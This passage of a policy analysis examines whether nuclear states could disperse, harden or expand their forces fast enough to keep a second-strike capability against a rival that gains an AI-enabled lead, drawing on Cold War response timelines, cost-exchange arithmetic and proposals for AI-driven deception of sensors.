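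$$p^* = \frac{C_{\text{needless}}}{C_{\text{needless}} + C_{\text{late}}}$$

where $C_{\text{needless}}$ is the cost of responding to a false threat and $C_{\text{late}}$ is the cost of failing to respond to a real one.

Suppose failing to respond to real preparations would mean a loss of 100 units. Decoys that cost one unit are worth buying if the probability that the rival is preparing a disarming strike is above 1%, while new submarines that cost 20 units are worth buying only if it is above 17%. In the earlier example, the radar constellation would justify buying the decoys but not the submarines, and the fleet for following submarines would justify buying both. A government can therefore start to respond before it has settled what its rival intends.

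The calculation also depends on how much error a state can tolerate. Jervis argued that states that could survive a surprise attack need not react to the first ambiguous sign. Russia's large arsenal gives it more room for error than China has. Even a modest missile defence on the attacker's side could matter to China if an attack had already destroyed most of its force.

False alarm seems to be the more common mistake among nuclear states, at least when the equipment is visible and plainly military. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Emerging Risks and Declining Norms in the Age of Technological Innovation* finds that rivals tend to assume the worst about one another's nuclear programmes, although many may be defensive.

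Zhao finds the same habit in Washington and Beijing, which each see their own forces as a response to the other's. Three Russian experts write in Russia Matters' *Entanglement* that politicians and military experts, including in Russia, firmly believe that escalation would be deliberate. People who believe this are likely to mistake an accident for a deliberate act.

Governments have also mistaken threatening programmes for harmless ones, mostly when the programmes had innocent labels. The Soviet Union presented its biological weapons plants as medical ones, and the United States described its new warhead fuze as part of routine maintenance.

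The evidence that states mistake ordinary modernisation for preparations to strike has limits. Governments gain diplomatically from sounding worried, so their statements may exaggerate their fears. Disputes like the one over THAAD also attract attention, while systems that rivals correctly ignored leave little record. There are also few cases of real danger. According to Pimpale, the United States was briefly able to disarm the Soviet Union in the 1950s, but one case from so long ago is a poor guide to whether a threatened state would recognise the danger today.

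Responding early is also risky. Acton thinks China may be moving towards a policy of launching its missiles while under attack, perhaps only during crises, which would make a false warning more dangerous. China's growing arsenal has also strengthened American calls for more deployed warheads, and those calls reinforce Beijing's suspicions. Karl Mueller, in his chapter in Kreps and colleagues, warns that a state could attack first because it fears an AI-enabled disarming strike, even if such a strike were technically impossible.

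Early alarm also does not guarantee a useful response. China and Russia have paid most attention to missile defence, and building more missiles and gliders is a sensible way to counter it, but this would not help hide submarines from better sensors.

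## How fast nuclear states can disperse, harden and enlarge their forces

A threatened government can move its bombers in hours but may need more than ten years to put a new submarine to sea. The times below run from the government's order and exclude any political delay before it.

| Time to take effect | Countermeasure | What it mainly protects against |
|---|---|---|
| Minutes, if the equipment exists | Launch on warning | Warheads aimed at silos |
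| Hours to days | Dispersing bombers, submarines and mobile launchers | A surprise attack on known bases |
| Weeks to months | Decoys, covers and new patrol patterns | Better sensors |
| Months to a few years | Uploading stored warheads | Defences that stop warheads one at a time |
| Three to ten years or more | New silos, submarines, delivery systems and warheads | Depends on the design |

### Moving forces out of their bases

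On 22 October 1962, as the Cuban missile crisis became public, the US Air Force began sending 183 B-47 bombers to 33 civilian and military airfields. It also kept about an eighth of its larger B-52s in the air. It could act this quickly because it had kept some bombers on ground alert, ready to take off within 15 minutes, since October 1957. A third of the force was on alert by May 1960 and half by July 1961.

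On 27 February 2022, President Putin ordered Russia's nuclear forces onto higher alert. Two days later, mobile launchers were driving through Siberian forests and nuclear submarines were in the Barents Sea. The military called these movements drills and may have planned them before the order. Within about a month, France reportedly had three of its four missile submarines at sea, instead of the usual one.

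Dispersal protects forces only if the attacker cannot reach the new locations. Kristensen and Korda (2026), in *World nuclear forces*, report that Russia spread many of its bombers among the Belaya, Dyagilevo and Olenya airbases during 2025. Belaya was one of the bases where Ukrainian drones destroyed bombers that June.

High alert is also hard to keep up. British missile submarines now stay at sea for 150 to 200 days at a time, up from 60 to 70 in the 1970s, because refits of the other boats have run late. According to Kristensen and Korda, the long patrols may have contributed to accidents and operating errors. An attacker's buildup would last years rather than the weeks a crisis might last, so a state that responded only by dispersing would have to keep its crews out much longer than they are used to.

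China has more to do before its forces are ready, because it keeps most of its warheads in regional depots and a central store in the Qinling mountains, and special units would have to take them by rail and road to the missile brigades. Analysts describe six stages of alert, from everyday readiness to a formal launch order. Kristensen and colleagues expect a nuclear attack on China to follow a period of tension, which would give the units time to deliver the warheads, but the surprise peacetime attack in Pimpale's scenario would not give them that time.

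### Decoys, covers and new patrol patterns

In the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq hid its mobile Scud launchers under bridges and used convincing decoys. American and allied aircraft hunted the launchers for six weeks, but a later survey for the US Air Force found no firm proof that they had destroyed any. Sensors have improved greatly since then, and Israel claimed to have destroyed a third of Iran's launchers in June 2025.

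Covers can also go up quickly, as they did over the Yumen silos in 2024. An army could similarly roof over road junctions near its garrisons. If a launcher and four similar trucks entered a covered junction and each left by a different road, an attacker with perfect satellite coverage would still have to follow all five.

A navy can change its patrol areas from one voyage to the next, so the whole fleet can switch within a few months. The new areas still have to be deep enough, within missile range of the target and reasonably safe from the rival's submarines.

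### Uploading stored warheads

Many American and Russian missiles carry fewer warheads than they could. Uploading means filling the empty places with stored warheads, so it requires no new missiles or warheads. *United States nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) puts the American stockpile at about 3,700 warheads. *Status of World Nuclear Forces* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2025), a table updated for 2026, lists about 1,930 of those as in reserve. Russia has 1,796 deployed strategic warheads and about 810 more in reserve.

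Crews can load extra bombs and cruise missiles onto bombers within days. Adding warheads to submarines takes months, because each boat has to return to port. A Trident missile can carry eight warheads but has four or five on average, so filling all 20 missiles on one boat would add about 70 warheads. Land-based missiles take longest, because technicians have to visit the silos one by one.

New START, the treaty that limited each side to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads by its counting rules, expired in February 2026. Kristensen (2026) reports that Russia said it would keep to the treaty's main limits in the near term, and estimates that Russia's Yars missiles carry only three warheads each. The Biden administration hinted at uploading (adding warheads to existing missiles) but did not do it, and the second Trump administration did not do it in 2025. But Congress had already set aside $62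 million, which the Navy could not commit before March 2026, to reopen the four missile tubes that the Navy closed on each of its 14 submarines under the treaty. Outsiders will now find it harder to tell whether either country has begun uploading, because the two governments no longer publish treaty data.

Uploading is most useful against defences that have to hit each warhead separately, such as the 44 American ground-based interceptors. The 70 warheads added to one submarine would outnumber them. Uploading doesn't help against interceptors that hit a missile while its engine is burning, since one hit destroys every warhead on board. It also does nothing to hide a submarine, and an attacker that found the boat would destroy more warheads at once.

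### Building new forces

The United States built two new nuclear forces very quickly in the late 1950s and 1960s. One used Minuteman, a solid-fuel missile kept ready in a silo, and the other used Polaris, the first American ballistic missile carried by submarines.

| Programme | Approval | First weapons ready | Full force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minuteman | February 1958 | October 1962, 10 missiles | April 1967, 1,000 missiles |
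| Polaris | December 1956 | November 1960, one submarine with 16 missiles | 1967, 41 submarines with 656 missiles |

The Polaris program took just under four years to produce a first usable weapon. The Navy saved time by cutting open an attack submarine already under construction and inserting a missile section. Minuteman took four years and eight months, after which the Air Force added about 18 missiles a month for four and a half years.

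Today's programmes are slower. Sentinel, the American replacement for the Minuteman missile, is at least four years late, so Minuteman will stay in service until at least 2050. The first American Columbia-class submarine is 17 months late and will not begin patrols before 2031. Britain started building its Dreadnought-class submarines in 2016 and expected the first in 2028, but now expects it in the early 2030s.

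Russia's Sarmat missile is more than eight years behind schedule, and most of its test launches have failed. Russia also spent ten years building the *Khabarovsk*, a submarine that will carry the Poseidon nuclear torpedo. Kristensen and Korda blame Russia's delays on sanctions, weak industry and the demands of the war in Ukraine.

These governments were replacing forces that still worked, so they could tolerate delays that a frightened government might not. The 1960s programmes had top national priority and show that a faster pace is possible. Even at that pace, a wholly new missile would arrive near the end of the two to five years that Pimpale allows for an attacker's buildup. Adding silos for a missile already in production is quicker, as China's recent construction suggests.

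### What other nuclear states have and plan

The Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *World Divided over Nuclear Weapons as Arsenals Grow* (2026) reports that the number of usable warheads worldwide rose by 141 in 2025, the ninth annual increase in a row. Most of the smaller nuclear states are enlarging or improving their forces.

| State | Usable warheads, early 2026 | Main plans |
|---|---|---|
| China | 620 | More silo missiles and submarines, and a new bomber |
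| France | 290 | A larger stockpile, two more bomber squadrons by 2035, new submarines from the mid-2030s |
| Britain | 225 | A ceiling of 260 warheads, four new submarines, 12 nuclear-capable F-35A aircraft |
| India | 190 | A fourth missile submarine in 2027, missiles with several warheads |
| Pakistan | 170 | A sea-based force, a missile with several warheads |
| North Korea | 60 | Larger missiles, more plutonium and enriched uranium |

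France announced in March 2026 that it would enlarge its stockpile but did not say by how much, according to the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Weapons*. North Korea could increase its arsenal by half fairly soon because it has enough material for at least 90 warheads.

China would need more plutonium to grow its arsenal beyond about 1,000 warheads. In 2023 it had about 2.9 tonnes available for weapons, enough for about 1,000 warheads at roughly three kilograms each. By some estimates, two fast-breeder reactors under construction in Fujian could produce 330 kilograms of weapon-grade plutonium a year, enough for about 110 more warheads annually. But the first reactor was still in testing in early 2025, and a year later Kristensen and colleagues could not tell whether it was generating electricity. China says both reactors are for civilian use.

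Larger stockpiles add little protection if most of the weapons are in the same few places. Britain normally has one missile submarine at sea, carrying about 40 warheads. If an attacker could find it, 35 more warheads ashore would not help much. A second submarine at sea would help more, because the attacker would have to find both.

### Launch on warning

A government that already has the equipment can switch to launch on warning with a single order. Launch on warning requires infrared satellites to detect the exhaust of rising missiles, radars to confirm the attack, and reliable links between leaders and launch crews. It also requires missiles with warheads fitted that can be launched within minutes. The United States and Russia have all of this, and they own nearly all of the 2,100 to 2,200 warheads that Kristensen and Korda count as on high alert.

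The silo missiles escape only if

$$T_{\text{flight}} > T_{\text{detect}} + T_{\text{decide}} + T_{\text{launch}}$$

Pimpale thinks leaders would need at least 15 minutes to assess an attack and order a response. With two minutes for detection and three for launching, the total is at least 20. A missile that takes 30 minutes to arrive would leave at most ten minutes to spare, but one that takes ten would land well before the defender could fire.

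Distance gives some protection against faster missiles. China's Yumen silo field is about 1,800 kilometres from the nearest coast, so a submarine would have to come close to shore to hit it in ten minutes. Weapons already in orbit would not have this problem. An attacker could also use cyberattacks or false signals to make the defender's leaders doubt their sensors, which would lengthen $T_{\text{decide}}$.

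China seems to be moving towards what its military calls an "early warning counterstrike". It probably had five early-warning satellites by early 2025, and its missile forces practise responding to warnings of attack. In a 2021 drill, a battalion was told that a missile would hit it in five minutes, and its commander fired immediately instead of evacuating. The Arms Control Association's *Beijing Fills Missile Silos, Claims Continuity* reports that China launched several intercontinental missiles in quick succession in December 2024, after a similar test in September 2023. *Continuity and Change in China's Nuclear Posture* (2026) also finds that China is increasingly interested in early warning counterstrike, while keeping its policy of never using nuclear weapons first.

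Kristensen and colleagues are more cautious, and think the same satellites and drills could simply help China disperse its forces and fire quickly in a crisis. The 2021 battalion may not have had nuclear missiles. Xi Jinping's purges of senior officers also make him less likely to trust the military with armed missiles in peacetime, and China could not retaliate with silo missiles that have no warheads.

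The main danger of launch on warning is a false alarm. In November 1979, test data entered the live American warning system, which then falsely showed a large Soviet attack. In June 1980, a faulty computer chip caused two more false alarms in the United States. In September 1983, Soviet satellites mistook sunlight on clouds for five missiles, but the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, guessed correctly that the warning was false. In January 1995, Russian radars detected a Norwegian research rocket, and President Yeltsin's aides activated his nuclear briefcase.

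That is about one serious episode every four years. If each had a 1% chance of causing a launch, the risk over 20 years would be about 5%. In 1979, officers checked the satellites and radars directly and found no missiles. A state that expected an attack to arrive in ten minutes would have less time for such checks, or might let officers or machines fire without waiting for its leaders.

### When building more missiles stops working

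Pimpale expects an AI lead to turn the cost-exchange ratio against the defender. Building more silos and submarines would still protect the defender for a while, since the attacker would have to expand its forces too. But each new silo might eventually cost the defender more than the attacker would pay to defeat it.

The attacker can defeat a new missile in its silo or in flight, so the cost-exchange ratio depends on both:

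$$R = \frac{W + sI}{M}$$

Here $M$ is the defender's cost for one more missile and silo, $W$ is the attacker's cost for the warheads aimed at it, $s$ is the chance that the missile survives them, and $I$ is the attacker's cost of stopping a survivor in flight. Adding missiles favours the defender if $R$ is above one.

Suppose a missile and its silo cost $100 million, and the attacker aims two warheads at them, costing $20 million each. Press puts the chance that two warheads destroy a silo at 96%, so the silo's chance of surviving, $s$, is 4%. By the Congressional Budget Office's figures, stopping one more missile takes 780 interceptors in orbit at $22 million each, or about $17.2 billion.

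| Case | Cost to stop a survivor | Chance of survival | Ratio $R$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBO's interceptor prices | $17.2 billion | 4% | 7.3 |
| AI cuts the attacker's costs tenfold | $1.7 billion | 4% | 0.7 |
| The defender also halves its own costs | $1.7 billion | 4% | 1.5 |
| The defender instead makes its missiles harder to find or hit | $1.7 billion | 20% | 3.5 |

Pimpale is therefore right that a large enough cost advantage can shift the ratio in the attacker's favor if the defender only adds silos. But this assumes the defender's costs stay the same. Pimpale expects even Russia to have open-source AI, though several years behind the leaders, so its costs should fall somewhat too. Improving survival helps the defender more than halving its costs, because each additional weapon that survives means the attacker must buy hundreds more interceptors.

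The example assumes that all the surviving missiles launch together from the same region. If they launched one after another, the same interceptors could stop more of them and the attacker would pay less. The ratio also doesn't account for wealth. The American economy is more than ten times the size of Russia's at market exchange rates, so the United States could win a spending race even at 3.5 to one.

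### Finding other places to hide

Fearon thinks the defender can avoid much of this race by changing where it keeps its weapons or how it delivers them. Writing in Kreps and colleagues, he suggests hiding bombs on the seabed, in remote orbits or even inside the attacker's country. He argues that if smugglers can bring in large amounts of drugs, a government could probably bring in small nuclear devices.

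Some of these ideas could be more dangerous than the problem they are meant to solve. An attacker that discovered a hidden bomb in one of its cities might treat it as an act of war, and the government that put it there could lose control of it. A bomb in orbit would break the Outer Space Treaty. Putting weapons on the seabed is more practical, and Poseidon shows that Russia already wants a way around missile defences.

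Fearon also passes on a suggestion that missile submarines could hide in large lakes, where foreign navies cannot follow them. If a one-megaton depth charge destroys submarines within 3.6 kilometres, as Pimpale estimates, an attacker would need at least 780 of them to cover Lake Baikal and 2,000 to cover Lake Superior. Lake Qinghai in China is less promising because it is only about 30 metres deep, barely enough to cover a large submarine. Any lake fleet would take years to create, because it would need a shipyard on the shore or a way to bring the submarines in by land.

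The defender can also move its launchers at random. If a crew rolls dice to choose its next hiding place, no amount of intelligence will let the attacker predict the choice, so the attacker has to see where the launcher goes.

### Using AI to confuse the attacker's sensors

In his 2023 book *Deterrence Under Uncertainty*, RAND researcher Edward Geist argues that deception can keep a disarming strike infeasible even if the attacker has far better AI. He says the attacker's main difficulty is combining data from many sensors into one reliable picture.

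Suppose three satellites each see ten trucks, and software has to work out which sightings belong to the same truck. There are

$$(10!)^2 \approx 13 \text{ trillion}$$

ways to match them. Computer scientists call problems of this type NP-hard, meaning that no known method solves every large case exactly in a reasonable time. This doesn't make the attacker's task hopeless, because approximate methods often work well. Software can also rule out most of the matches at once, since a truck cannot jump 100 kilometres in a minute. Geist's argument is stronger where the data are missing or false, since a faster computer cannot recover what the sensors never recorded.

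In 2019 Geist and Marjory Blumenthal proposed in War on the Rocks that AI could run "fog of war machines", automated planners that create confusion on purpose. *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare* (Burdette, 2026), a RAND study, develops the idea as part of a contest between hiding and finding. According to ScienceBlog's *The Next War Will Be Won by Whoever Has the Most Expendable Robots*, such a system would direct swarms of decoys, send false radio traffic, move real forces when no satellite was overhead and sometimes let the enemy see a real unit to add to the confusion.

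The RAND study supports Geist's argument but is not an independent check on it, since RAND's publications page, *Edward Geist*, lists the study among his works. The study also deals with warfare in general, where an army can gain a lot by finding most of its targets. A disarming strike requires finding nearly all of them, which makes deception more useful to the defender.

Suppose a state has 100 mobile launchers and 900 decoys. If the attacker's software identifies 95% of the launchers but mistakes 10% of the decoys for launchers, the attacker would fire at 95 launchers and 90 decoys, and five launchers would survive. The attacker could instead fire at all 1,000 objects if it had enough warheads and knew where each one was.

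*To China's War Planners, AI is Just Another Thing to Deceive* (Singer and Graham, 2025) describes how Chinese troops are already learning to change how vehicles look to cameras, radar and heat sensors, and to feed false data to an opponent's AI.

An attacker could expose every decoy of the same design with one software update, whereas it has to deal with each extra missile separately. A defender should therefore use several kinds of decoy and hide some until a crisis, although its crews would then have less practice with the hidden ones.

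### When one response is enough

Polaris shows that a single response can stay effective for decades. The Soviet navy never learned to follow American missile submarines reliably, although it had far longer to try than the United States took to build them. Soviet submarines were easier to follow, and for decades the Soviet Union built quieter boats while the United States improved its listening equipment.

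One response is likely to be enough if the attacker needs much more time or money to defeat it than the defender needs to repeat it. The race continues if the attacker can respond quickly. If the attacker takes $c$ months to defeat each countermeasure and the defender then takes $d$ months to field another, the defender is vulnerable for this share of the time:

$$\frac{d}{c+d}$$

If new decoys take six months to field and the attacker takes 18 months to see through them, the defender is vulnerable for six months of every 24, or a quarter of the time. If AI cuts the attacker's time to three months, the defender is vulnerable for six months of every nine, or two-thirds of the time. A defender with worse AI faces this danger if, as Pimpale claims, the side with better AI will adapt faster.

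The defender can avoid these gaps by developing the next countermeasure before the current one fails. The attacker also has to know it has succeeded, which is difficult if the defender has kept some decoys hidden. Even so, a state that relied entirely on deception would have to keep winning this contest for as long as its rival had the better AI.

Pimpale suggests two other ways the weaker state could protect itself. It could sabotage its rival's AI programme, but only before the lead became too large, and the most extreme forms would probably start a war. The two states could also agree to limit satellites, interceptors or the computing power used for weapons research. Pimpale doubts that the leading state would sign, because it would give up an advantage and get little in return. That could change if the weaker state's countermeasures were cheap enough to make the advantage expensive to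 keep.

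## Whether governments could react fast enough

A countermeasure that takes weeks to carry out can still come years late if a government is slow to order it. In the four cases below, governments facing a new strategic threat took between four months and more than four years to choose a response, then nearly four years or longer to put it into service.

| Threat became known | Decision | First weapons in service | Time to decide | Time to build |
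|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sputnik, October 1957 | Minuteman missile, February 1958 | October 1962 | 4 months | 56 months |
| Soviet SS-20 missile, October 1977 | NATO deployment plan, December 1979 | November 1983 | 26 months | 47 months |
| Reagan's missile-defence plan, March 1983 | Soviet countermeasures, July 1987 | April 1991 | 52 months | 45 months |
| US exit from the ABM Treaty, June 2002 | Avangard glide vehicle, February 2004 | December 2019 | 20 months | 190 months |

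### Sputnik and the SS-20

The US Air Force had already done much of the work for its response when the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first satellite. According to the National Park Service's *History of Minuteman Missile Sites*, a small team under Colonel Edward Hall had been working on large solid-fuel rockets since 1956. In August 1957 Hall wrote the specifications for a new solid-fuel missile in two weeks. After Sputnik, he took a longer-range version to the Pentagon, and in February 1958 the Air Force and defence secretaries approved it within 48 hours.

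Two expert reviews had warned in February 1954 that the Soviet Union might be ahead in long-range missiles, and the US Air Force had sped up its own programme that year. But in July 1957, three months before Sputnik, the US government was cutting missile deliveries and overtime to save money. It had already been warned, so Sputnik mainly changed how much it was willing to spend.

Building still took nearly five years. The second Minuteman base, at Ellsworth in South Dakota, shows how long silos take to build even when the missile design is finished. The Air Force got authority for the extra missiles in June 1960, then spent 15 months choosing the site, getting access to the land and hiring a builder. Crews worked three shifts a day, seven days a week, and all 150 silos were fully operational 25 months after work began. The first 20 silos took nearly 22 months, so most of the protection came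 at the end.

The SS-20 was a mobile Soviet missile that could reach Western Europe but not most of the United States. It entered service in 1976, and in October 1977 the West German chancellor, Helmut Schmidt, drew public attention to the growing imbalance in Europe. NATO governments did not agree on a reply until December 1979, when they decided to station 572 American missiles in Europe while offering talks to limit them. The missiles were still in development, so NATO planned to begin deployment in 1983. An alliance is likely to decide more slowly than one government, because every host country has to accept the weapons.

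### The Soviet answer to Reagan's missile defence

President Reagan announced the plan that became the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI) on 23 March 1983. Soviet leaders immediately accused the United States of trying to escape retaliation, but their planning hardly changed. Podvig's *Did Star Wars Help End the Cold War?*, which draws on internal Soviet documents, reports that the commission overseeing the arms industry had about 20 meetings on its agenda for the third quarter of 1983, none of them about SDI.

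In July 1985 the Soviet government approved two large research programmes, one for ground-based defences and one for space weapons. Most of the projects already existed, and the arms industry used SDI to get more money for them. The Politburo, the top Soviet leadership, did not ask for faster work on countermeasures until after the Reykjavik summit in October 1986. Nine months later the ministries presented a cheaper plan, which included faster-burning missiles, decoys and weapons against American satellites. The Soviet Union took 28 months to choose its first response to SDI and another two years to choose a better one.

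Some of that delay was reasonable, because a Soviet commission had concluded that prototypes of laser and similar weapons were unlikely before about 2000. Moscow could decide quickly when the American weapon was further along. In November 1984, it ordered an aircraft-launched anti-satellite missile two weeks after the second American test of a similar weapon, but the Soviet missile never reached flight tests.

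The April 1991 date in the table refers to an improved version of an older anti-satellite system. Engineers had been working on it since at least 1984, so 45 months understates the building time. The Soviet Union never fielded the missile countermeasures in the plan. It kept them as contingency plans in case arms talks failed or the United States left the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which limited both countries' missile defences.

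Pimpale writes that the Soviet Union heavily expanded its warhead stockpile in the 1980s in response to American missile defence. The documents give little support for this in the case of SDI, because they show that Soviet leaders were extremely reluctant to respond by enlarging their offensive forces.

### Russia after the ABM Treaty

The United States did leave the treaty, in June 2002, and Russia could draw on one of the old Soviet projects. Engineers had proposed a warhead in 1987 that would glide through the upper atmosphere to get past missile defences, and had flown a test vehicle in 1990. Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces (2018), Podvig's research website, lists the later tests. The project apparently got approval after a demonstration to Russia's leaders in February 2004, but the next test came almost eight years later. Several tests probably failed, and officials nearly cancelled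 the project around the end of 2014.

The first regiment with the glider, now called Avangard, became operational on 27 December 2019 (Dahlgren 2019, *Russia Deploys Avangard Hypersonic Weapon*). That was more than 17 years after the American withdrawal, and Russia planned to have only 12 of the missiles by the end of 2027. A country that already has a design may still take many years to deploy it.

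In March 2018 President Putin presented Avangard and five other weapons, including the Sarmat missile, a nuclear-powered cruise missile and an undersea drone (Cooper, *Russia's Invincible Weapons*). He described them as a Russian response to the American withdrawal that went beyond "protests and warnings" (TASS, *Russia makes rapid headway in making new strategic weapons*). Sarmat may only now be entering service. Satellite images from June 2026 show loading equipment around a silo in Siberia, but not the missile itself (Shoaib 2026, *Satellite photos reveal Russia's "Satan II" nuke may have entered service*).

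Russia had little reason to hurry, because American defences could not have stopped its large arsenal, as the Arms Control Association's *New Russian Weapons Raise Arms Race Fears* points out. The governments in the other three cases were not about to lose their ability to retaliate either. All four also chose new weapons, the slowest kind of response. So although their delays are a fair guide to how quickly worried governments respond, a government that expected to be disarmed within a year or two would probably respond faster.

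### A worked comparison

The following numbers are illustrative. Suppose a buildup takes 36 months and a rival first notices it in month 12. The rival needs six months to work out what it is seeing, 12 months to decide and three months to disperse its forces. Dispersal is complete in month

$$12 + 6 + 12 + 3 = 33$$

which is three months before the attacker is ready. The table compares this with a slower response and a faster buildup.

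| Buildup | First noticed | Response | Response ready | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 36 months | Month 12 | Dispersal, 3 months | Month 33 | 3 months early |
| 36 months | Month 12 | New silos, 30 months | Month 60 | 24 months late |
| 18 months | Month 6 | Dispersal, 3 months | Month 27 | 9 months late |
| 18 months | Month 6 | Dispersal approved in advance | Month 15 | 3 months early |

Even if the rival understood the threat and ordered the silos on the day it noticed the buildup, they would not be ready until month 42, six months too late. The rival would have to rely on dispersal from month 33 to month 60, keeping crews and equipment away from their bases for 27 months.

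For dispersal, the time spent deciding matters most. In the faster buildup, governments take 18 months to interpret what they see and decide what to do, which is as long as the buildup itself. Approving dispersal in advance shortens this by 12 months.

In both examples the rival notices the buildup a third of the way through. If that holds for a buildup of any length $B$, and $R$ is the total time for interpreting, deciding and carrying out the response, the response is in time if

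$$B > \tfrac{3}{2}R$$

Dispersal takes 21 months in all, so it would be finished in time if the buildup lasts more than about 32 months. If the government has approved dispersal in advance, 14 months is enough. New silos take 48 months in all, so they would be ready in time only if the buildup lasts more than six years.

The past cases suggest how much the 18 months could vary. The first table measures delays from the day the threat became known, so they include both interpretation and decision. If governments took four months, as the United States did in 1957–58, dispersal would be ready in month 19 of the slower buildup and month 13 of the faster one, in time for both. If they took 26 months, as NATO did, it would be ready in months 41 and 35, too late for either. A national leader can order a dispersal much more easily than an alliance can agree on new missiles, but the leader still has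 to believe it is necessary.

The comparison also assumes that dispersal works. Being three months early helps very little if the attacker can track the defender's forces after they leave their bases.

### The case that the attacker wins the race

Pimpale estimates that the buildup would take two to five years from when a state gains a sufficient AI lead. By the rule above, a 24-month buildup would finish before an unprepared rival could disperse its forces. Even a 60-month buildup would finish before a rival could build new silos.

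The low estimate of two years is hard to reconcile with the rest of Pimpale's analysis, in which missile defence is what makes a disarming strike viable and takes three to five years to build. A two-year buildup would therefore need a head start, such as interceptors already in orbit for another purpose. If the buildup took three years, dispersal would be just in time on the illustrative numbers.

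Pimpale's stronger argument, that the side with better AI would adapt faster, applies after this first round. The rival's options would also get worse the longer it waited, because extra silos and submarines help most before the attacker has built its sensors and interceptors. In this argument, the outcome depends on how fast the attacker can deploy equipment, and Pimpale accepts that nobody yet knows how much AI will help with that.

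Very fast AI progress would make hesitation more dangerous. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Winter-Levy and Lalwani discuss a "fast takeoff", in which AI goes from below human ability to far above it within weeks or months. That could leave countries temporarily vulnerable and shift the military balance from one year to the next. Even the pace of late 2026 is hard for governments to keep up with. If the length of the tasks AI can complete doubles every 3.6 months, it grows about tenfold during a 12-month decision, so ministers could approve a plan based on an outdated view of their opponent's capabilities.

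*Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* draws a comparison with the Cold War, when long-range missiles arrived gradually enough for each side to diversify its forces. The United States would have been strongly tempted to strike first if it had possessed fully developed missiles in the mid-1950s, when the Soviet Union still relied on bombers and had no nuclear submarines in service. The essay predicts that AI will advance military research by years or decades at once, which could create a similar situation. But it also predicts that missile defences will take years to build, long enough for a rival to add warheads or sabotage the unfinished system.

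If the attacker already had the hardware and lacked only the software, a sudden advance in AI could cut the last stage of the buildup to weeks. No response in the table would then be in time unless the rival had started it much earlier.

### What slows the attacker

The attacker also has to pass budgets, write new doctrine and persuade its own officials. Its leaders would worry about whether the public would accept a first strike. Winter-Levy expects all this to lag behind the technology, but calls the length of the delay unknowable and thinks it will vary greatly between states.

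The Strategic Defense Initiative is one measured example of how fast governments react. The US government formally established the programme more than nine months after Reagan's speech proposing it, and never deployed the defences. The Soviet Union took over four years to settle on countermeasures, but the delay did it no harm because the United States was even slower. Golden Dome has also started slowly.

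A delay in the attacker's buildup helps the rival only if it comes after the rival can detect the plan. If the attacker in the faster example needed another year after construction to train crews and test the whole system, its buildup would last 30 months, and the rival's dispersal in month 27 would be in time. A year of secret argument before construction would give the rival no extra warning. A public budget debate would help more, because it would reveal the plan before there was anything to photograph.

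AI could also speed up the defender, but mainly in the stages that already take the least time. If it halved the time for interpretation and dispersal in the faster example, dispersal would be ready in month 22 or 23, still more than four months late. To be ready in time, the government would also have to decide in about seven months instead of 12. AI can prepare options and test them in war games, but ministers would still have to agree on one.

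Governments can make some of these decisions beforehand. Lalwani suggests bringing AI experts into nuclear planning, which could shorten the time it takes to understand a new capability. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, propose that the United States develop ways to counter fast-changing AI-enabled forces and make its own AI industry harder to disrupt, whatever course the technology takes. A government could also agree in advance on what would trigger a dispersal. It would have to choose the trigger carefully, because dispersing after every ambiguous launch would exhaust crews and alarm the other side.

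### Whether rivals would notice the AI lead itself

A rival can watch the AI projects that would make a fast buildup possible, without waiting for factories and satellites to appear. Delaney's article *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, considers whether China would recognise the danger if the United States were about to build artificial superintelligence (ASI). ASI here means AI that is better than people in every strategically important field.

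Delaney thinks China would probably have time to notice and respond if AI improved over months or years. China has capable intelligence services and strong reasons to follow American AI closely, and American AI projects are unlikely to be secure enough to keep China out. Delaney gives about a 70% chance that China would come to expect a near-total loss of power if the United States alone had superintelligence. That estimate is a personal judgement about AI in general, not specifically about a disarming strike.

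The article also gives reasons to doubt that governments could react fast enough. A large breakthrough could produce a sudden jump. Many influential people in China appear sceptical that today's language models will lead to superintelligence, so China could be working on other methods if those models succeeded. Stealing a laboratory's results is also much easier than predicting what an unprecedented technology will do to the military balance.

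Delaney gives two more reasons why China might not attack or sabotage American AI projects. China might expect to copy American advances quickly and see no need for drastic measures. Or progress could come in small steps, with no obvious moment to respond. Either could also delay a decision to order silos or submarines.

Early warning of this kind matters most for the slow responses. In the 36-month example, the silo programme takes 48 months from first notice to completion, so the rival would have to become alarmed at least a year before the buildup began. A growing AI lead might provide that warning, but satellite pictures could not. The rival's government would then have to justify heavy spending on silos by what another country's software could do, which is harder than justifying it with photographs of interceptors.

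### Whether more time would help

*Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* takes a position between the two camps, arguing that nuclear forces buy time but that only a state with its own AI industry can use it. China has such an industry. Uncertainty about a first strike would hold the United States back, and China could meanwhile use AI to improve its forces, which would prolong the uncertainty. The essay therefore concludes that the United States probably could not overcome China's deterrent, even if it reached advanced AI first.

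Russia has many more warheads and more varied forces than China, but almost no ability to compete in AI. According to the essay, Russia's economy and armed forces would become obsolete if other countries' automated industries grew explosively. Smaller nuclear states are weaker still because they have fewer warheads to intercept and rely more on other countries, as North Korea does on China for coal and food. In this account, the leading state could outgrow its rival and demand one concession at a time, each too small to be worth a nuclear war.

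The essay compares this with the Soviet collapse, which the cost of the arms race helped cause. Podvig agrees that military spending was a heavy burden on the Soviet economy, but finds no evidence that SDI or the response to it added much. Winter-Levy gives North Korea as a counterexample. The United States and South Korea together have about a thousand times its economic output, yet they can rarely force it to give way on anything it cares about. A poor state can apparently resist a far richer one for a long time if it can still retaliate.

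The disagreement depends on how long cheap countermeasures keep working against better AI. Russia could remain secure without matching American or Chinese AI if netting, decoys and unpredictable movement keep defeating new sensors. But if each of them fails within months, Russia's arsenal would protect it only temporarily, and it might have to get advanced models and computing power from China. Its deterrent would then depend partly on Beijing.
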